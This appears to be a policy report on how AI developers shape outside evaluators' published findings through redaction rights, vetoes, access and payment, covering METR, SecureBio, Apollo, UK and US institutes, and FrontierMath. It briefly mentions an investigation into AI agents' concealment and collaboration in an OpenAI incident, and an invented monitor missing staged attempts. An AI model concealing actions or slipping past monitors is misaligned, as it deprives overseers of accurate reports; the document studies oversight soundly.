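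METR dropped both criticisms from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. In the original, METR reports a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version it reports no issues with the presentation, and notes in a footnote that this assumes Anthropic makes the correction. METR's overall verdict is the same in both versions, and it recommends that readers use the original.

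If a developer corrects its report in response to a review and the reviewer then publishes only a revised review, the public never learns about the original error, even if everyone acted in good faith. Here, both versions of the review are public, so readers can see the error and why the complaint about it disappeared. METR also promised a further update if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinion.

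The two versions show only how Anthropic's corrections to its own report affected the review. The appendix does not explain how METR's 14 April draft changed before 27 April, or which changes followed comments from Anthropic.

METR's next review of this kind came in October 2026, and Anthropic could still block it or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed this in its opening lines. Anthropic made no redactions. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made minor changes to wording and methodology but changed none of its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new system for outside evaluators, and expected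 different terms in future.

The first few lines mention this veto, whereas METR disclosed OpenAI's similar power over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in a footnote and Anthropic's power over the May review in an appendix.

### The incident investigation at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discloses terms for the three researchers' work on the Hugging Face incident, none of which gave OpenAI a general veto. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the high-level scope and terms of the engagement, but it could redact any other non-public information.

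The exception for scope and terms is narrow but valuable, because it allowed the investigators to tell readers that OpenAI could remove evidence.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on a scope of seven questions. These covered the models involved, the instructions given to the agents, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is a fair one, though its answer might shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

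The investigators also listed what they had agreed not to examine, so readers can see what the report leaves out. The list includes how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded related events before and after. Limits like these can keep a fact from the public as effectively as a redaction, but they leave no gap in the text because nobody writes the passage.

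Press coverage included some of this. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted the investigation to certain dates, which it gave as 7 to 13 July. The agreed period was longer, though nearly all the transcripts came from those days.

Within the agreed scope, the investigators marked redactions in several ways. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly braces, with angle brackets around anything whose meaning they were unsure of. They used square brackets to show where they cut words from the agents' messages. Elsewhere they state, in the text or in a note, that OpenAI removed some numbers and, in one place, context about how it had trained and used the main model involved.

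With these marks, readers can usually see that something is missing and roughly what, but it's harder to tell whether it matters. In one note, Wijk and colleagues say they don't think the removed technical details were material. They add no such judgment where OpenAI removed context about the model's training, which might matter a good deal to someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's released models could behave in the same way. The redaction summary statement doesn't resolve this, because it says that OpenAI removed nothing else important "except where explicitly noted", and a noted redaction could be crucial or trivial.

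The investigators and OpenAI had to agree on the wording of these notes. If they had failed to agree on how to describe an important removal, the investigators would have said so in the summary statement. That gave OpenAI a reason to accept a fair description, since a warning at the top of the report would probably have attracted more attention than a bracketed note later in the report.

OpenAI's influence went beyond confidentiality. Wijk and colleagues write that they also edited structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback, while standing by their substantive claims. METR had said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did not alter its tone. A change of emphasis can affect a reader as much as a missing sentence. For example, moving a damaging finding from the summary to page 40 deletes no text, so no redaction mark would record it.

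The investigators attribute claims they could not check. They write that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, and add that they noticed no evidence of redaction. Readers can therefore distinguish the investigators' own observations from OpenAI's assurances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they could not confirm a few details that they added to the report after leaving OpenAI's premises.

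OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. In it, the company writes that the assessment by METR and Redwood Research had informed its analysis and that the two groups would publish an independent report. The assessors had not seen OpenAI's account before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the mention of their work does not mean they endorsed it.

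### What METR could not show in November 2026

Anthropic gave METR much greater access for the assessment of AI research that METR published on 5 November 2026. In the assessment's first paragraph, METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions.

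METR printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that the table and other descriptions in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR quoted Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but didn't say whether it would have made the same cuts itself. The reason is plausible, because an account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to a competitor. It is a commercial reason and, for anyone worried about the pace of AI development, also a safety reason.

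The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz calls unfortunate, so outside researchers can't check whether METR missed one.

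Readers lost more from the redactions because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, a reader who trusted METR's competence would have lost little by not seeing it. But equally competent people might draw different conclusions from ambiguous evidence, and readers without access could not assess it for themselves.

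Even so, Anthropic could not stop METR from disagreeing publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day, under the same redaction terms. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

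Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, included a more reassuring sentence about external testing. That sentence may have been accurate at the time, since METR's later work drew on much more evidence. But a reader who relied on the system card would have been more reassured than one who waited for METR's own report.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI prohibits redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. METR's summary of its terms with Anthropic, from the same month, contains no such rule, so METR's main protection is the right to tell readers what kind of evidence is missing.

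### SecureBio's policy of publishing its own report

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio says in its principles for model assessment that it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It shares the text with the developer beforehand. The developer can identify confidential business information for redaction, but cannot redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

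The policy also covers redacting hazardous information, which comes up more often in biosecurity than in most other testing. SecureBio withholds material that appears in a reference set of dangerous biological content, or that outside experts from academia, civil society and governments advise against publishing. The developer does not decide what is too dangerous to include. SecureBio promises to say whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It does not promise to say whether the reason for a redaction was safety or confidentiality, and readers of a report about pathogens will tend to assume it was safety.

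SecureBio cites as examples its GPT-5.5 report, which it published independently of OpenAI, and its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can check whether reports like these follow SecureBio's principles. Each public report should state whether SecureBio took funding, which model versions and settings it tested, when it had access, whether the access was sufficient, and whether redactions affected the conclusions.

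Both examples are OpenAI models, so they don't show how the policy works under Anthropic's terms, which reportedly require SecureBio to get permission before publishing. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the spirit of SecureBio's rule against hiding unfavourable findings, because a developer could refuse permission for the whole report instead of redacting an unfavourable result.

SecureBio's principles and the press account of Anthropic's terms may both be accurate. SecureBio's commitment to publish applies only "where public disclosure is appropriate", and it might consider disclosure inappropriate if the developer refuses. It may also have written the principles before it agreed to Anthropic's terms, since the latest example in them dates from the summer. SecureBio says it will keep a time-stamped log of changes to the principles, so readers should be able to see whether it revises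 this commitment.

### Powers held and powers used

Developers' formal powers have not reliably predicted how much they removed. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews in May and October, but it redacted nothing from either. METR mentioned no veto in its redaction summary for November, yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The kind of material involved probably explains the difference. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's risk report, while METR's November assessment drew on extensive internal data that competitors would like to have.

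With greater access, an evaluator has more evidence for its conclusions and the developer has more to remove. A heavily redacted report may therefore rest on much better evidence than an unredacted one, whose evaluators may have seen little that anyone would want to redact.

| Report | What the developer could do | What the evaluator disclosed | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company risk assessment, May 2026 | Remove or anonymise any non-public fact about itself; leave silently before approving any | The terms, and that companies removed some supporting details without a mark | Whether any company left; how many removals went unmarked |
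| Review of Anthropic's argument on automated research, May 2026 | Redact sensitive information; veto the review | The veto, the dates of each draft, the absence of redactions, and two versions of the text | How Anthropic's comments affected METR's earlier drafts |
| Incident investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information except the scope and terms | The questions in and out of scope, marks where OpenAI cut text, and edits to emphasis and tone | Whether some of the marked cuts were important; how far the edits went |
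| Review of Anthropic's argument on misalignment, October 2026 | Redact any part; veto the review | The veto, the absence of redactions, and minor edits after feedback | What METR would have concluded with more access |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence, with a table of what METR could not discuss | The evidence itself, and whether other experts would interpret it as METR did |
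| SecureBio's own reports, under its stated policy | Identify confidential business information for redaction; at Anthropic, reportedly refuse permission to publish | Funding, access, and whether redactions affect the conclusions | Whether SecureBio has results that it could not publish |

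## What do government institutes disclose about developer review?

METR has told readers when a developer could block its text, though sometimes only in a footnote or an appendix. Government institutes test models from the same developers, often before release, but have said much less about this. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart have both described how they work with developers without saying whether a developer may read a draft report, ask for changes or stop publication.

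When a government institute doesn't disclose whether a developer could review its report, the developer may have had a veto, a courtesy copy or neither. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included a note disclosing OpenAI's approval right. Without the note, OpenAI would still have held that right, and the evaluation would have looked more independent than it was.

UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

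### The US centre's agreements

The US centre announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Even someone who knew the 2024 terms could not assume they still apply.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements without quoting them. The centre can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from other parts of government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. NIST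 does not say who may publish the results or who sees a draft.

The agreements' purposes may be one reason. NIST says they support information-sharing, encourage voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. An institute that writes mainly for officials may rarely need terms about publication, and a developer has less to fear from a frank report that stays inside government. When such an institute does publish, though, readers need to know whether they are getting the whole report or a version prepared for the public.

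By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not released. OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. NIST doesn't say whether the centre's agreements contain a similar clause. If they do, the centre could not publish its findings on such a model without permission while the model remained unreleased.

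Outsiders can try to obtain documents through freedom-of-information law, but with limited success so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the Trump administration's voluntary AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It isn't clear whether those documents include any contracts with developers.

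AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre. Nothing in AP's account suggests that a developer asked the centre to stop publishing, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

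### What UK AISI shares with developers

UK AISI gave its fullest account of its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published while it was still called the Safety Institute. The institute argues that outside evaluations often get their legitimacy from the evaluator's independence and lack of conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. It also cautions that the science is too new for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

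The institute describes in some detail how it handles commercially sensitive information. It follows government security procedures and adds its own measures. Staff see only what their role requires, and each main AI company and each pre-release test has a code name. These measures prevent leaks of confidential facts, but they don't show who decides whether such facts can go into a published report.

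UK AISI wants enough testing time to report its results to the developer before the model's release. The developer therefore learns the findings before the public does, as usually happens when a nonprofit evaluates its model. But the institute can share its findings without sharing the text it will publish, so a reader who is told "we shared our findings with the developer" still doesn't know whether the developer read the draft.

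Information can also be withheld from the developer. UK AISI writes that it is still working out how to disclose findings that bear on national security to a developer. It also wants companies to have enough information to trust its results without learning its full testing methodology. METR's difficulty with Anthropic and OpenAI was mostly that the developers held the confidential information. A government institute also has confidential information, so a developer that reviewed its draft might be arguing about the wording of a test it could not fully examine.

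Before it receives a model, UK AISI writes and approves its experiments and a draft report, including the kinds of claims and headline statements it expects to make. It does this to save time and improve quality under pressure, but the practice also gives the institute a dated draft that predates any comment from the developer. If the institute published that draft beside the final report, readers could see which planned claims had disappeared. They couldn't tell whether the results, the institute's reviewers or the developer had caused a change, but they would know what to ask about.

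Sometimes the developer writes the account. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a blog post about working with the two institutes to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. UK AISI welcomed the posts, sent readers to the companies' websites, and added that its tests had benefited from non-public tooling and details of safeguards. Readers therefore know that confidential information was involved, but not whether either institute could correct the companies' accounts or whether the companies had a say over the institutes' own.

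### Two possible editors

Readers of a nonprofit evaluator's statement mainly have to ask what the developer could change. A government institute also answers to a government, which can have its own reasons to cut a passage.

Suppose a government institute had written the invented finding about the monitor that missed 14 of 40 staged attempts. The developer might have it removed under its contract, officials might classify it because a hostile state could use the same trick, or a minister's office might cut it to avoid embarrassing a company that is about to invest in the country. The published text would have the same gap in all three cases. In the last two, a statement that "the developer requested no changes" would be accurate but would mislead a reader who took it to mean that nobody had changed anything.

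The US Freedom of Information Act exempts classified material and confidential commercial information from release. A 1987 executive order also generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing commercial information it supplied in confidence, so that it can object. This process gives developers a limited form of review whatever their contract says, but it covers only records that someone has requested, not reports that the agency chooses to write and publish. The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also protects information given in confidence and commercial interests, although officials must weigh commercial interests against the public interest in disclosure.

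These laws can also help readers. A public body has to justify refusing to release its contract with a developer, and a requester can challenge the refusal, whereas a nonprofit can keep its contract private indefinitely if both sides want to. The Protect Democracy Project has found that a challenge can take a lawsuit and still not produce the documents.

The evidence that politics may affect the US centre's findings is recent and thin. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. AP gives no example of an altered finding. Critics worry that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. It may need both, since it has no permanent director and its budget of $10 million a year is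 about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The reporting arrangement still matters to readers, because if an institute has to consult the White House, a passage could be removed from its findings even when no developer has exercised a right to remove it.

### Access that a developer can refuse

Developers don't have to let either institute test a model before release. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access, and says this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing.

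A developer that can decline a test has less need of a right to edit the report, because it can avoid a report altogether if it expects bad results, and readers may never learn that it refused. Readers learned from the press that Anthropic had skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1. The British government did not criticise the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with industry partners "including Anthropic", and pointed out that it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. An institute that would like to test the next model too would naturally answer this way, and the response shows how dependence on access can affect what officials say about a developer even where nobody reviews their words.

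A foreign government can also obstruct an institute's access to models. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, and had dropped the request by 11 October. It is unclear whether the request affected Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. The request reversed an earlier arrangement, described in UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, in which the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

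### Models that need no permission

The US centre has also evaluated Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so the developer need not be involved, as with METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models. The institute doesn't have to sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer, and the developer supplies no secrets that it could later ask the institute to remove, so it can complain only after publication.

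An evaluation done without the developer's cooperation gives readers the clearest answer about developer review, but it lacks most of the inside information that cooperation provides. The evaluator can also have its own interest in the result. NIST lists the state of international AI competition among the things its agreements help the government understand, so an American agency that reports on a Chinese model is describing a rival's product. It therefore matters whether the agency tested American models in the same way and published those results as fully. If it needed an American developer's permission to publish them but nobody's permission to publish the Chinese results, the public record could make the Chinese models look worse even if every report were accurate.

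### The institutes' advice to other evaluators

The two institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 account of what members agree on, says evaluators should explain their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work, and make their main findings clear to non-specialists. The members left open how much evaluators should share. They described this question as a conflict between openness about methods and the risk of helping someone reproduce a dangerous capability, and did not mention developers' wishes for confidentiality.

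In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document covers tests that software can score, mostly of capability. It explains how to choose objectives and how to design, run and debug a test, but it has no section on publishing. It also excludes the interpretation of results, where a developer's edits would probably matter most.

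Its advice on record-keeping would still help in a dispute over wording. It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, and record which settings they tried and discarded. With these records, an evaluator could show an arbitrator, or a later reader with access to them, that a deleted sentence had been justified. The guidance also treats approval of a draft report before testing as best practice, as UK AISI does.

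Canada's AI Safety Institute comes closer to addressing developer review. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published on the institute's behalf, tells evaluators to be as open as possible by default. The minimum disclosures include the evaluator's relationship with the developer and any potential conflict of interest, so that readers can consider possible bias and decide whether they need more independent tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the Canadian post a case for maximum transparency.

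The Canadian advice does not mention a developer's right to review, edit or block the text. An evaluator could follow it by writing "we tested this model under an agreement with its developer" without mentioning the agreement's approval clause. The reason Canada gives for disclosing the relationship applies at least as strongly to that clause. A reader deciding whether to look for another test would want to know that the developer had approved the statement about this one.

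Its list of material to withhold has a similar gap. The list covers hazardous test data, details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, and test questions that would lose their value if developers trained on them, and the evaluator decides what to hold back. It omits the developer's trade secrets, although protecting confidential information is the main reason developers give for reviewing evaluators' reports. The advice on audiences mentions developers only as people who may need detailed findings to fix their models. An evaluator that followed the advice closely could tell readers about every passage it removed for safety and still have no guidance on what to tell them about passages the developer removed.

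### Freedom to publish in joint tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independence more broadly in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November. They ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval. Under their definition, undue influence can come from the developer or from whoever supplies the evaluator's computers, data or access. They applied these questions to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint tests that members of the international network ran between November 2024 and July 2025.

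Kenya is the only African member of the network. In the second joint test, which covered several languages, its staff labelled and analysed the models' answers in Kiswahili. Singapore led that test and ran it for ten languages on its own platform. Kenya had a larger part in the third test, which covered AI agents. Its researchers built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored and analysed Kenya's results. Kenyan staff are listed as co-authors of both reports.

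Kenya is named as a co-author of the statement. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the materials, and they recommend that participants in such exercises be free to publish separately. The right to rerun tests and the right to publish separately depend on each other. The software that scored the agents' answers was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a Kenyan researcher might well have wanted to challenge a result in Kiswahili. She could have objected to the wording, but if she couldn't rerun the test, she would have had little new evidence for a published dissent. Anthropic's redactions in November left outside experts in a similar position.

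The case is limited evidence of who controls a text. Adan and colleagues worked from public documents and stress that a country may have had a role that nobody reported. Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models in any of the three tests, so low income cannot be the whole explanation. Either country may have chosen its role. The published roles also do not show whether the developers of the tested models saw any of the joint reports in advance.

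Adan and colleagues grade an evaluator's independence as high if it controls the design, running and publication of its tests, and as partial if it controls design and publication but relies on resources that someone else can withdraw. UK AISI's pre-release work would probably be graded no higher than partial, even if no developer has ever had a say over its reports, because Anthropic could decline to supply Mythos 5.1.

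The scale has no obvious place for an institute that has enough computing power and expert staff to run every test it wants but needs a developer's approval to publish. Adan and colleagues recognise that such an evaluator could exist. So far they have graded only the African projects, where a lack of resources was usually the more pressing limit, and they plan to apply their questions to evaluators in high-income countries next.

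## How do payment and access give a developer influence over wording?

Like the UK AI Security Institute, private evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Many also receive benefits from the developers they assess, such as fees, free use of models or the prospect of more work. An evaluator's reliance on a developer for models, information or future engagements is called *access dependence*. It can affect what an evaluator writes even when the developer has no right to change the text, because the evaluator knows it could lose access or future work.

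### How a draft softens without an editor

An evaluator can soften a verdict before the developer sees a draft, as in the invented case of the faulty monitor. It also has to decide whether to put the monitor's misses in the first paragraph, and whether to write "missed 14 of 40" or "caught most". An evaluator that hopes for another invitation can pick the mildest wording every time without writing anything false, and may not notice it is doing so.

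The pressure on an evaluator depends on what it could lose and whether anyone else could replace it. Fees are fairly easy to replace, since foundations and governments can also pay salaries. Developers also give evaluators free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using a model, but an evaluator with enough money could buy these, at least for models on public sale. But only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model, its raw chain of thought or an account of the company's internal incidents, so no donor can replace early access.

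Repeat engagements add to the pressure because so few companies build the most capable models. All twelve evaluations that METR lists as done in partnership with developers covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, includes seven reviews, tests and evaluations done with Anthropic's cooperation and published between October 2025 and November 2026. An evaluator with a schedule like this may be negotiating access to one model while it writes about another, and readers may not know about the negotiation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR assigns information about its funding and its relationships with labs to one of six confidentiality levels, and only the lowest level is public.

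Developers can also choose a different evaluator next time. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk. AI developers may have more freedom than those banks did, because banks needed a rating to sell their securities to many investors, whereas a developer can usually release a model without any outside assessment.

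There is some evidence that evaluators can criticise a developer without losing access. METR criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026, and by October it had deeper access to Anthropic than any other outside evaluator. Anthropic may value a critic because a critic's praise is more credible. But METR is unusually well known, and readers can't learn from its published work what criticisms it decided not to write.

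### What METR admits about its own relationships

METR depends on companies for access, and has said this affected its Frontier Risk Report even though the four participating companies had no right to approve it. In a note to the report, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions.

METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions it contested and left out some unflattering claims, which it described as neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

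Any careful author would drop a weak claim that has little to do with the main argument, so the important question is whether METR would also have dropped an equally weak and irrelevant claim that flattered a company. METR doesn't address this, but it lists the omissions as an effect of its relationships, which suggests that it held unflattering claims to a higher standard than it otherwise would have.

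Readers could have lost more because METR avoided comparing the companies. METR had non-public information from four competitors about how they monitored their agents, and probably nobody else outside the companies could have compared them. A customer or regulator would want to know if one was clearly worse than the rest. METR had good reasons to hold back, since the companies had not shared identical information and might not have joined a study that ranked them. Still, leaving out comparisons most benefits a developer that does badly.

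METR's redaction summary statement covers only material that the companies removed, so it would not show any of these omissions. The new terms ended the companies' right to approve the report, but METR still had to think about working with them again.

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. Readers can't check this independently, because METR could hardly list the omitted claims without making them. Its admission that it left out some unflattering material is still useful, because it suggests that the full picture was, if anything, slightly worse for the companies.

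### What evaluators disclose about payment

| Evaluator | Payment from developers | Other support | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None for its risk assessments | Donations; free model access and tokens | Its general policy, and any conflicts it could not mitigate in reports assessing companies |
| SecureBio | Costs in some engagements, nothing in others, and never dependent on results | Early access to models | Whether it took funding, in every public report |
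| Apollo Research | Usually a market-rate fee, never dependent on results | Investors, some philanthropy, and a product business | Some details of its conflict-of-interest policy |

METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from people who work at frontier developers. Its rules used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a series of short posts, METR's founder wrote that it was open to donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding.

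METR has had no trouble raising money elsewhere, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still uses "significant free tokens" from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and its general account of its funding doesn't include their value. METR could presumably pay for more of its own usage, which would reduce its reliance on developers for everyday work, but not for early access.

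SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment but bars developers from any organisational or financial control over its work. Its disclosure rule is the most useful of the three for readers because it puts the information in the report itself. Someone who reads only a METR report may have to find the general policy on another page to learn that METR took no fee.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. There is a good case for paying evaluators, since donations may not grow as fast as the demand for testing, and donors who fund free assessments are in effect covering a cost that profitable companies could bear. Apart from this pay, Apollo does not accept grants or investments from organisations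 it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the developer, as a former employee who still owns shares would.

Two months later, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors and began building a product that monitors AI agents. Daniel Kokotajlo took one of the three seats on its board as "mission director". He is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

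Apollo planned to market its product first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, so it could sell monitoring to a developer whose models it evaluates. Its rule against grants and investments might not cover such a sale. Apollo might then soften a finding to keep a customer, or stress the weakness of a developer's monitoring to sell its own product.

Larger commercial firms are entering the field too. In September 2026 Anthropic formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing one developer's work more easily than a small evaluator could, but it might still want to keep the contract.

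OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's 2025 post on external testing. OpenAI said it never ties payment to whether the results are positive or negative.

SecureBio and Apollo both have a rule against payment that depends on results. This prevents the crudest kind of influence, a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer could still pay the same fee for a harsh report as for a mild one and then not hire the evaluator again.

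### FrontierMath and the funder that Epoch AI could not name

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. On 20 December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support, though earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

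The thanks did not make clear what OpenAI had paid for or received in return. The following month, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding. Its author complained that the mathematicians had not known about it, and that many had believed the problems would stay private to Epoch. Fortune (2025) identified the author as an Epoch contractor.

According to the main terms Epoch AI then published in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. It would get only the questions for those. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement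 and received it shortly before the o3 launch.

OpenAI controlled whether Epoch could tell the public who had paid for the benchmark, but had no say over Epoch's findings. Who had paid was still important, because anyone comparing o3 with a rival's model would have wanted to know that only OpenAI had most of the benchmark's answers.

Epoch gave slightly different accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. In its later clarification, Epoch wrote that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts may be true if the restriction covered only OpenAI's name and access. Epoch had mentioned lab funding to some of the mathematicians but not all, so the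 contract doesn't fully explain why so many were unaware.

None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at the time that Epoch had not yet verified the score, though he personally believed that OpenAI had not trained on the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Others on LessWrong asked for the agreement in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that even a written promise would help, since outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept it. Several also pointed out that a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score.

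Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the contract. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they joined, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists donations of $70,000 or more, with dates and amounts.

FrontierMath was a benchmark, not an attestation about risk, but an evaluator could sign the same kind of clause. It then couldn't follow a rule like SecureBio's, which is to disclose its funding in every public report. An evaluator that wants such a rule has to secure the right to disclose before it accepts the money, because the funder has little reason to grant it afterwards.

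### Proposals to reduce the dependence

If developers paid into a common fund, no evaluator would have to rely on one company for its fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. The fund would select and pay the assessors.

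A voluntary fund depends on its contributors' willingness to keep paying. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back, but the board still depends on the company for further funding. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory by law, as it is for the American body that oversees company auditors. Evaluators would receive their money at agreed milestones, such as collecting the data or delivering the final assessment, and would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures.

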